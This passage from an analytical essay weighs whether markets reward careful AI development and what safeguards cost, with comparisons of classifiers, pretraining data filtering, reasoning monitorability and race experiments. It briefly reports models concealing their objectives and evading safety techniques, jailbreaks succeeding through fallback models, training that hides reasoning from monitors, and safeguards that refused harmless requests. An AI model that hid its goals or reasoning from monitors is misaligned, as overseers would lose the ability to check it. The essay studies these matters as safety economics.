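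Sutton's essay gives a reason to expect this gap in understanding. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to build into machines, so he wants them to stop building in their own ideas about thought and build in only methods that can discover that complexity. Developers who follow this advice can improve a system without knowing what it has learned. This makes progress easier to buy, but safety researchers then have to work out what the system has learned.

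Researchers' familiarity with current architectures is a good reason to be wary of replacing them, especially with systems that learn only from reward, but it is a much weaker reason to develop them quickly. A slower developer could keep the same design and give researchers more time to study it, provided that no rival reached AGI first with a different one.

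## The case that careful development pays

Care helps firms sell their products in many industries outside AI, although the race models assume that it puts a firm at a disadvantage. Airlines want reliable engines, and a carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes loses customers in addition to paying damages. If AI buyers behave the same way, a careful developer can recover at least part of its costs, and a careless one may lose more from accidents than it gains from speed.

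### What each incentive requires

Askell and colleagues trace the usual incentives for making safe products to market demand, liability law and regulation. They think all three apply to AI developers, but more weakly than in other industries.

Market demand rewards careful development only if buyers care about safety and can recognise it, either before they buy or from later failures. The developer must also know how safe its own system is, because an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety. Finally, it must expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, or its reputation will not be worth protecting.

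Developers' knowledge of their own systems may be getting worse. In the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

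Liability law can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. It works if victims can trace the harm to a company that can afford to compensate them. Regulation can prevent harm before it happens, but regulators who cannot measure the risk may make their rules too strict or too lax. Developers may also move to a country with looser rules.

Facial recognition shows how demand and liability can both fail to make safeguards profitable. A company may not want anyone to use its system to suppress political speech, but if it isn't liable for misuse, safeguards may cost it more than they bring in. Microsoft therefore called for regulation that would make all companies invest in reducing the risks.

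Askell and colleagues also expect market demand and liability to do little to encourage careful development if AI advances in a sudden leap. A company years ahead of its rivals could profit from its lead without pleasing customers, and courts might respond too slowly or be unable to enforce their judgments. Rules that apply before release would then matter more.

### A model in which rivalry raises safety

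Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market where safety saves firms money. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the firms make their decisions in this order:

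1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

A firm's cost for each sale is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b sets the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The firm trains the model on k examples of its own, and the provider trains it on n more general ones. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general examples help less with the firm's particular task, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents.

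A firm keeps adding examples until another one costs as much as it saves. Its total safety level, k + n^ρ, is then (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of an example and A is the profit the firm loses for each unit increase in its cost per sale.

Competition affects safety through A. Having fewer accidents lowers a firm's costs and lets it take business from its rivals, but the firms as a group gain nothing when customers move between them. A is therefore larger for a firm acting alone than it would be if the firms decided together, by a factor of (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ), where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are.

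These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. With four firms and γ = 0.8, the factor is 3. Let β be 1, and let the unit of money be the price a firm pays for one training example. If the firms would jointly choose a safety level of 100, each firm acting alone chooses 100 × √3, or about 173. A firm that moves from 100 to 173 by itself gains 54, largely at its rivals' expense. If all four move, each ends up 31 worse off.

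The firms again face a prisoner's dilemma, but this time each tries to get ahead by being safer. Customers benefit because lower costs lead to lower prices.

This doesn't mean that more competitors make products safer. If nothing else changes, the model gives these safety levels:

| Number of firms | Level each firm chooses | Level that maximises joint profits | Level that is best for firms and customers together |
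|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 203 | 157 | 217 |
| 4 | 173 | 100 | 164 |
| 10 | 127 | 48 | 108 |

As more firms enter, each sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents, so safety falls, though more slowly than the firms would jointly prefer. The last column includes customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products but excludes direct harm they suffer from accidents.

### Why the provider may do too little

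In Tsoy's main model, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens, so it gains from safety only because firms will pay higher fees for a safer model. One round of training by the provider helps every firm, which can make the training very cost-effective, but the provider has to share the savings with its customers.

Suppose one of a firm's own examples costs 1, one of the provider's costs 1/40, and ρ is 0.5, so that 1,600 of the provider's examples are worth 40 of the firm's. The provider spends 40 on these examples and saves each of the four firms 40, or 160 in total. If it can collect half of the savings in fees, it receives 80. Producing 6,400 examples instead would cost another 120 and save the firms another 160, but the provider would receive only 80 of that. It therefore stops at 1,600, even though the provider and the firms together would gain if it continued.

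The provider does even less if it charges by usage instead of charging a flat subscription. A usage fee raises a firm's cost per sale, so the firm loses business and the provider can collect less of the savings. In the example, its training would be worth 29 to each firm instead of 40.

The final products are no less safe in either case, because the firms add enough training of their own to reach a safety level of 173. The provider's restraint wastes money but causes no extra accidents. It does cause extra accidents when the provider's training is so cheap that firms do none themselves. If the provider's examples cost a two-hundredth as much as the firms' examples, a provider on flat fees chooses a safety level of 182, while the best level for firms and customers together would be 221. Preventable accidents are then about 22% more common than they would be at 221.

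Tsoy expects competition among providers to change their fees more than their safety training, as long as customers can't switch easily. If switching were effortless, price competition would leave providers with no profit.

Tsoy's results differ from those of the race models mainly because Tsoy's model assumes that extra safety training never weakens or delays the product. It also assumes that firms know how safe the provider's model is when they negotiate, which removes the information problem that worries Askell and colleagues. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training.

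### What business buyers have paid for

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether customers will pay for safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI.

Anthropic has done well commercially. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In April, it overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*). By October, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

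So a company can present itself as the careful developer and still win customers, but it is much less clear that customers chose it for its care. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and Anthropic's main strength is software. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) attributes the company's position to its programming tool Claude Code, which had 54% of the business market for AI coding and is hard to remove once customers have built it into their development process. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI could rise as Anthropic did, through a strong coding tool and a popular agent, and safety is not a factor in the comparison.

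The ranking also depends on the measure. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, so customer counts are a poor guide to revenue. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building AI agents. Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. None of these figures shows how much safety, as opposed to capability, price or convenience, influenced customers' choices.

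Buyers pay extra for quality. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, although cheaper models were available and average prices had fallen 21% in a month. Some of that quality is reliability, and a coding agent that makes fewer mistakes is both more capable and safer to use. A better test of demand for safety would compare spending on two models with the same abilities and price but different safety records.

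Customers' reactions to safeguards are more revealing, because a safeguard can make a product less convenient without making it more capable. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses from its most powerful models for 30 days. The change affected organisations that had arranged for the company to keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes the change as safety work.

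The new policy seems to have cost Anthropic business. Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026) describes weaker demand than expected for the first widely available model under the policy. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth partly to data retention, but also to stronger competing models and unpopular releases. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) lists data restrictions, along with performance and price, among the reasons businesses readily switch models. That readiness to switch casts some doubt on PitchBook's view that customers are hard to dislodge.

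In September Anthropic announced a replacement developed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that still detects misuse but stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Eligible customers could return to zero retention until the system was ready. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that businesses could use it by late November. Customers apparently objected mainly to Anthropic holding their data, and the company found a way to keep monitoring for misuse without doing so.

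Customers also complained about refusals. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said its September models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% less often per session in cybersecurity work for some users. These percentages don't distinguish false alarms from justified interventions. Removing false alarms improves the product without reducing safety, but removing justified interventions makes it more convenient while leaving the people they protected less safe.

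The US government, as a customer, objected to Anthropic's refusal to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that the company thinks the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also warns investors of a possible political backlash against its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

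These cases suggest that buyers resist precautions that inconvenience them and mostly protect someone else. They don't show that buyers are indifferent to safety. Some of the misuse Anthropic wants to detect involves stolen customer credentials, so customers have their own reasons to want monitoring.

### Courts, insurers and public incidents

Courts can make a business pay for the errors of an AI system it uses, as Tsoy's model assumes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The sum was only about C$800, but the decision gave other businesses a reason to want accurate chatbots.

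Holding the provider liable as well may do less for safety than it seems to. Tsoy finds that if a law only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to recover the cost and safety doesn't change. Additional liability improves safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. If most are unavoidable, it mainly makes the whole business less profitable, which can reduce spending on safety.

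In Tsoy's model, legal minimum standards for either the provider or the firms using its AI never reduce total safety investment. But a very strict standard could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid that problem but require public money.

Insurance could turn the risk of an accident into a yearly cost for developers. An insurer that could tell careful developers from careless ones would charge the careless ones more. The insurer would need enough capital to pay claims and good evidence about the risk, which is scarce for accidents that have never happened. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to Mowshowitz, the company has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay only about 13% of the cost of a $1 trillion accident.

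Incidents can also hurt a developer even if nobody sues. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes expects failures by AI agents to lead to tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower adoption and a loss of trust among business customers. So far, adoption has kept growing despite frequent reports of misbehaving models. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses that pay for AI rose one percentage point in October, to 56.8%.

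That growth could hide a shift of customers from careless developers to careful ones, which would reward care. But an incident might also make buyers distrust AI in general. A careful developer would then lose sales because of a rival's mistake, and its precautions would earn it less.

### Everyday reliability and protection from catastrophe

Customers can judge everyday reliability from experience. Suppose a business gives an AI system 10,000 tasks a month. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks will fail about 120 times a year, and one that fails half as often will fail about 60 times. The business can see the difference, estimate what the failures cost and decide how much extra to pay for the better system.

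A business can't judge an AI system's risk of catastrophe from its own use of the system. If the system caused a disaster once in a billion tasks, a business that gave it fewer than 125,000 tasks a year would wait more than 8,000 years, on average, to see one. But if the whole world gave the system ten billion tasks a year, it would cause about ten disasters a year. Buyers also can't safely wait to learn from an irreversible disaster.

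Better information would solve only part of the problem. Suppose everyone knew that some safety work would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That work would be worth $100 million a year. If a million businesses would bear the losses equally, the work would be worth $100 a year to each, while each might pay $50,000 for a system that made fewer errors in its accounts. Each business would also be tempted to pay nothing and let the others fund the safety work, because it would be just as well protected.

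Financial disclosure has a similar gap. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and wants a second prospectus for the public. This might help regulators and voters, but it would not give customers much more reason to pay for other people's safety.

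Customers may still pay for some protection against catastrophe as a by-product of protecting themselves. Training a coding agent to stay within its instructions prevents it from deleting a customer's files, and might also help keep a more powerful agent under control. Rolfes points out that failures can do more damage as agents gain autonomy and access to real systems. Customers will therefore have stronger reasons to pay for control, even if they think only of their own losses.

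How much customer demand for reliability helps depends on whether the methods that prevent common failures also prevent rare, severe ones. They may not if a powerful model behaves well on ordinary tasks because it has learned what its users check. Customers would then see an excellent record and have no reason to pay for further work.

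## What careful training costs

Customers won't pay for protection against catastrophe, which would matter less if careful training were cheap. Developers have published useful figures on how much extra computing power careful training takes and how much it reduces performance, but much less on the staff and data it requires or the delay it causes.

### Computing power

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard early case. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to sample prompts. Contractors also ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the second scored highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement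 learning 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second.) Together, the two stages used about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives an outside estimate of roughly 0.3%.

These figures are out of date. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, largely to make models more capable, so it is hard to say how much of it counts as a safety cost.

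Filtering the pretraining data also takes little compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), with and without text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of documents. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then read the rest, using about 0.83% as many operations as the training.

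The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost around $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Filtering's share of chip time was much higher than 0.83%, perhaps 18%, because the chips ran far below full speed while filtering. But the filtering cost depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. At the same rate, filtering 20 trillion tokens would cost about $210,000, or about 0.15% of the roughly $140 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations.

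Safeguards that run while people use a model, by contrast, cost the developer money in every conversation. In 2025 Anthropic introduced classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the extra computing adds 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

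Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that these costs limited how far the company could deploy the system. They then changed it in three steps:

1. A single classifier now reads each answer alongside the question. This raised the cost by half, but also halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses.
2. A cheaper classifier screens everything first and passes on about 10% of the traffic. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
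3. A linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced, replaced the cheap classifier as the first screen. This cut the cost by a further factor of eight.

Raising 23.7% by half gives 36%, and dividing that by 40 gives 0.9%, close to the 1% that Anthropic reports for traffic to its Claude Opus 4 model. The refusal rate fell to 0.05% in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The percentages aren't perfectly comparable because the two versions were used with different models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a more expensive model. The new system was also harder to break, with one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts.

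A more recent check costs even less per conversation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude rate the safety of each conversation just after it responds, when the text is already in memory. At a 1% false-positive rate, the check catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because it runs after the response, it helps Anthropic find misuse but doesn't stop the first harmful reply.

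### Lost performance

Training GPT-3 on human feedback lowered its scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, but the model still scored below the original GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

The same training greatly improved the model by the measure customers cared about. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending on alignment was a better use of money than training a bigger model for their customers' tasks.

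But much of the improvement from training was in following instructions. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but its outputs were far more toxic than GPT-3's when asked to be toxic. A method that makes a model do what its user wants pays for itself, but it protects other people only when the user means well.

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) finds that training a model to reason makes it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restores the safety but weakens the reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as J(θ₀) − J(θ), the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score hasn't fallen. This definition doesn't count the computing, staff and time that safety training takes.

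Researchers have found several ways to reduce this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that uses shorter reasoning examples in safety training and another that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that losses depend on how researchers train and test a model, so researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

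The best recent evidence from a commercial model is close to a controlled experiment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model sold with two levels of safeguards, the stricter of which apply to Fable, the version for the general public. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's own table, that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, none of the tasks involved cybersecurity.

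Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 5.1. Fable 5, released 12 weeks before Fable 5.1, scored 42.0% on the same test. At the rate of improvement between the two, 5.1 points is about a month's progress. Part of that improvement came from safeguards intervening less often, so the underlying model improved more slowly and the gap may represent more than a month of progress.

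Anthropic tuned its safeguards conservatively partly to save time. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company did this so it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but would act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Anthropic similarly kept a wide safety margin while it worked on more precise classifiers. A developer that waited for the better classifiers would lose less performance but release its model later.

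The safeguards also undid a little of the safety they added. When they block an ordinary user's request, it goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack. In one of the tests paddo describes, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through a fallback model. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable with its fallbacks scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos alone.

### When safer training also works better

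Some safety methods improve performance. A developer can train a model on mathematics by rewarding only correct final answers, or by rewarding each correct step. Rewarding steps is safer in principle, because the model can't score well by reaching the right answer through reasoning that people would reject. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) finds that it also produced better results, which the paper calls a "negative alignment tax". The paper adds that it was unknown how far this would hold outside mathematics. The developer also pays more for data, because people have to check every step. The method would be harder to use in subjects where experts disagree about what a correct step is, even if the developer paid for more checking.

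*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a nearly free way to improve alignment. Adding synthetic text about AI to the usual pretraining data made models better aligned and had only a marginal effect on their general abilities. The method needs no new algorithm or architecture, so developers can easily add it to their existing training process.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

When a reasoning model writes out its steps, a person or another model can read them for signs of trouble. This has no direct expense, but to keep this check, developers have to turn down improvements that would let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

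OpenAI may recently have faced this choice. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique that improved the performance of the company's Astra model also makes less of the model's thinking visible.

Ordinary progress has a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out any steps, and that some architecture changes add to this ability. Reinforcement learning can also give a model more control over how its written reasoning looks. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models get smarter. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the link between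 better text prediction and hidden reasoning, and calls for every frontier developer to publish its own figures.

Keeping reasoning readable probably sacrifices more performance as models scale, since pretraining is meant to improve text prediction. To measure the loss, a developer would have to train two frontier models, one with the improvements and one without, and compare them. No such comparison seems to be public.

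Results from small models are mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's capability and how easy it is to monitor. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on instruction-following made the reasoning very easy to monitor but substantially reduced performance. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This made monitoring easier in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded. Such a repair could cost much less than giving up a better architecture, if it works on frontier models that can do most of their reasoning without writing it out.

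### Staff and data

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who helped produce about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 with ranked answers. To save money, the team usually had only one person judge each comparison, even though two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. More careful labelling would have multiplied the cost of this work, but that cost was low to begin with.

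Testing takes skilled people, but few by the industry's standards. The attempts to break Anthropic's 2026 classifiers took just over 1,700 hours, less than one person's working year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $340,000. The developers' own time probably cost more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists 29 authors. If each worked on the project for three months, at an assumed $1 million a year, their time would have cost about $7 million. That is more than a thousand times the cost of the chips for O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run, but less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a recent quarter.

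Careful training may be limited by the supply of experts and the capacity to review false alarms, rather than by money. Few people can tell a harmless virology question from a dangerous one, and a developer that wants more of these experts may have to wait. At a 1% false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 flags for a person or another system to sort through.

### Delay costs more than everything else

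The two-firm example from the beginning shows how these costs compare. A firm that waits a year alone lowers its chance of winning a prize worth 100 from 50% to 20%, and the discount rate is 10%. Suppose also that training costs each firm 20 and that the winner spends 30 on running the system. (These two numbers are invented.) If the chance falls evenly over the year, a three-month delay lowers it to 42.5%.

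| What one firm does | Loss of expected value |
|---|---|
| Adds human-feedback training, at 1.8% of the training cost | 0.36 |
| Adds the 2026 classifiers, at 1% of the running cost | 0.15 |
| Adds the 2025 classifiers, at 23.7% of the running cost | 3.56 |
| Accepts a loss of performance that puts it a month behind | 2.50 |
| Waits three months alone | 8.50 |
| Waits three months together with its rival | 1.18 |

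The classifier figures are half the full running cost because only the winner has a system to run. Waiting three months while the rival doesn't costs the firm more than 16 times as much as human-feedback training and the 2026 classifiers combined. As with the year-long delay, most of that loss comes from the rival's head start.

The ranking holds even if competition is much weaker. If a year's delay cut the firm's chance only to 45%, a three-month delay would cost 2.40, nearly five times the cost of the two cheap measures. The 2025 classifiers would then cost more than that delay, which helps explain why Anthropic worked so hard to make them cheaper.

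On these numbers, a firm would rather add 40% to its training bill than wait three months alone. It can therefore afford a lot of care if that care only takes more chips or more people working in parallel. Rivalry mainly raises the cost of care that has to happen in sequence, such as studying one model before training the next. A six-week pause like the one Anthropic announced would cost the firm about 4, eight times as much as the two cheap measures together.

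Most of the precautions that anyone has priced add very little to the cost of training. The complaint that careful training is too expensive therefore applies mainly to delay, which is expensive mostly because competitors keep working in the meantime.

### Why the published figures are low

This evidence has a selection problem. *Alignment Pretraining* says that developers are more likely to use a technique if it is simple to add and does little harm to a model's abilities. Researchers can measure a technique's cost in real use only after someone has adopted it, so the published costs come mostly from techniques that met these conditions.

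Selection is only part of the explanation, because some methods start with a high overhead that later falls. The classifiers' overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year, and they also got better. A developer that rejected them in 2025 because of their overhead would have overestimated what they would require in 2026. Other safety methods may not follow the same path. The classifiers' overhead fell because most conversations are harmless and a quick screen can dismiss them.

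The cheap methods also address limited problems. Filtering removes knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. No defence they tried withstood an attacker who both did this and retrained the model. Their models were small and not trained to be competitive. Classifiers guard against users who ask for something harmful. None of these methods was meant to control a system that is better at research than the people checking it and that may be hiding its goals. If such a system needs months of study before anyone can trust it, the low cost of today's measures is almost useless for estimating the cost of training it carefully.

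### Methods that nobody has run at full scale

The most ambitious proposals for careful development have no measured cost at all, because nobody has used them to build a frontier system.

Guaranteed safe AI, an approach set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the AI will stay within the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it will.

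There seems to be no published estimate of what this would cost for a general-purpose system. Writing the proofs is probably getting much cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. But that theorem has an exact one-line statement, and nobody has an exact statement of "don't help anyone start a pandemic" or a model of the world accurate enough to test it against. Engineers already have much of what they need for a narrow task such as controlling a power grid, so the method could be affordable there long before it is for a chatbot.

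Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has proposed a "Scientist AI" and founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. The system would explain the world and have no goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and block it if the chance was too high.

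Bengio and his co-authors don't seem to have published an estimate for training one at frontier scale either. The classifier figures give a rough idea of what the guardrail might cost to run. If checking an action took as much computing as choosing it, the guardrail would double the running cost. In the two-firm example, that is a loss of 15, more than the loss from the three-month delay. If a cheap screen could send only a tenth of actions for a full check, the loss would fall to 1.5 plus the cost of the screen. But the screen would then have to recognise a harmful plan that looks routine, which is what the Scientist AI is for.

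The cost of slow training in designed environments, the modern version of Turing's child machine, is the hardest to estimate, and again no estimate seems to exist. A developer would have to pay to build the environments and monitor what the system learned in them, but the delay would matter more. If training took 20 years, as it does for a person, a prize of 100 would be worth about 15 today, even to a firm with no rivals. If simulation could compress those 20 years into one, the prize would be worth 91. The value depends largely on how much of the experience has to happen at real-world speed. Training on code or mathematics can run as fast as the chips allow, but learning to live with people probably can't be sped up as much.

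## Whether competition makes developers less careful in practice

In theory, developers facing competition lose more by waiting than by taking any other precaution. It is harder to establish whether competition has made real developers less careful, because nobody can observe the same company building AI both with and without rivals. Researchers have had people play a simplified AI race for money, and have studied scientists who hurry to publish first. The AI companies' own conduct is more direct evidence, but hard to interpret because testing times and safety policies change for several reasons at once.

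### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

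A player who won or tied could still lose all earnings from the game in a "setback". The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general willingness to gamble to predict how that person played. The data supported neither. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 55.8% of choices were unsafe in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

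The rules of the game suggest why the maximum mattered so little. These are the points a player can expect from a game of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, next to what participants did:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against an always-safe rival | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 55.8% |
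| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56.4% |

One unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step and carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even in the 90% group, it raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to 99. Players in every group therefore had a strong incentive to be slightly less careful than their rivals, as in the race models.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after participants played differently than their model predicted. Its members made more unsafe choices, but those choices were hardly reckless, since two players who always chose the unsafe option earned slightly more than two who always chose the safe one. The groups also differed in composition, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% and 43% of the others. The difference in behaviour is not statistically significant in an analysis that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude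 to risk.

Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had done so. The effect was large enough to raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 70%. They also report that players took more risks when falling behind.

Exploratory findings like these deserve less weight than a successful registered prediction, because someone who tests twenty relationships that don't exist will, on average, find one that looks significant at the 5% level. Chance is very unlikely to explain the response to a rival's unsafe choice, but it could explain the effect of falling behind, which is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect of falling behind also depends on the player's last move. Among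 players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead took more risks, by the study's estimates.

The response to rivals may not be cause and effect. When the analysis is run in its registered form, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the effect shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses significance. The effect could still be real, since a pair may be reckless throughout because its members provoked each other early on.

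A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when the winner received a larger share of the reward, though the results varied with the contest's details.

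A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the externality that drives much of the concern about AI races. Participants might have been more careful if they could have ruined someone else's earnings, or less careful if someone else had shared the loss.

### Rushed work on proteins

Scientists also race, and some leave detailed records of how long their work took and how good it was. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In the method they examined, a scientist grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays and fits a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystal or the model usually gives a better structure, but a rival may publish first. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority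 in Science* (2025) finds that teams beaten to publication receive 21% fewer citations.

Their data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that holds nearly all published structures. They measured three things:

- **Competition:** two teams were in a race if they worked on the same or nearly the same protein, and the slower team had already submitted its structure when the archive released the faster team's.
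- **Speed:** the time from the X-ray experiment to submission. This leaves out growing the crystal, which can take longest.
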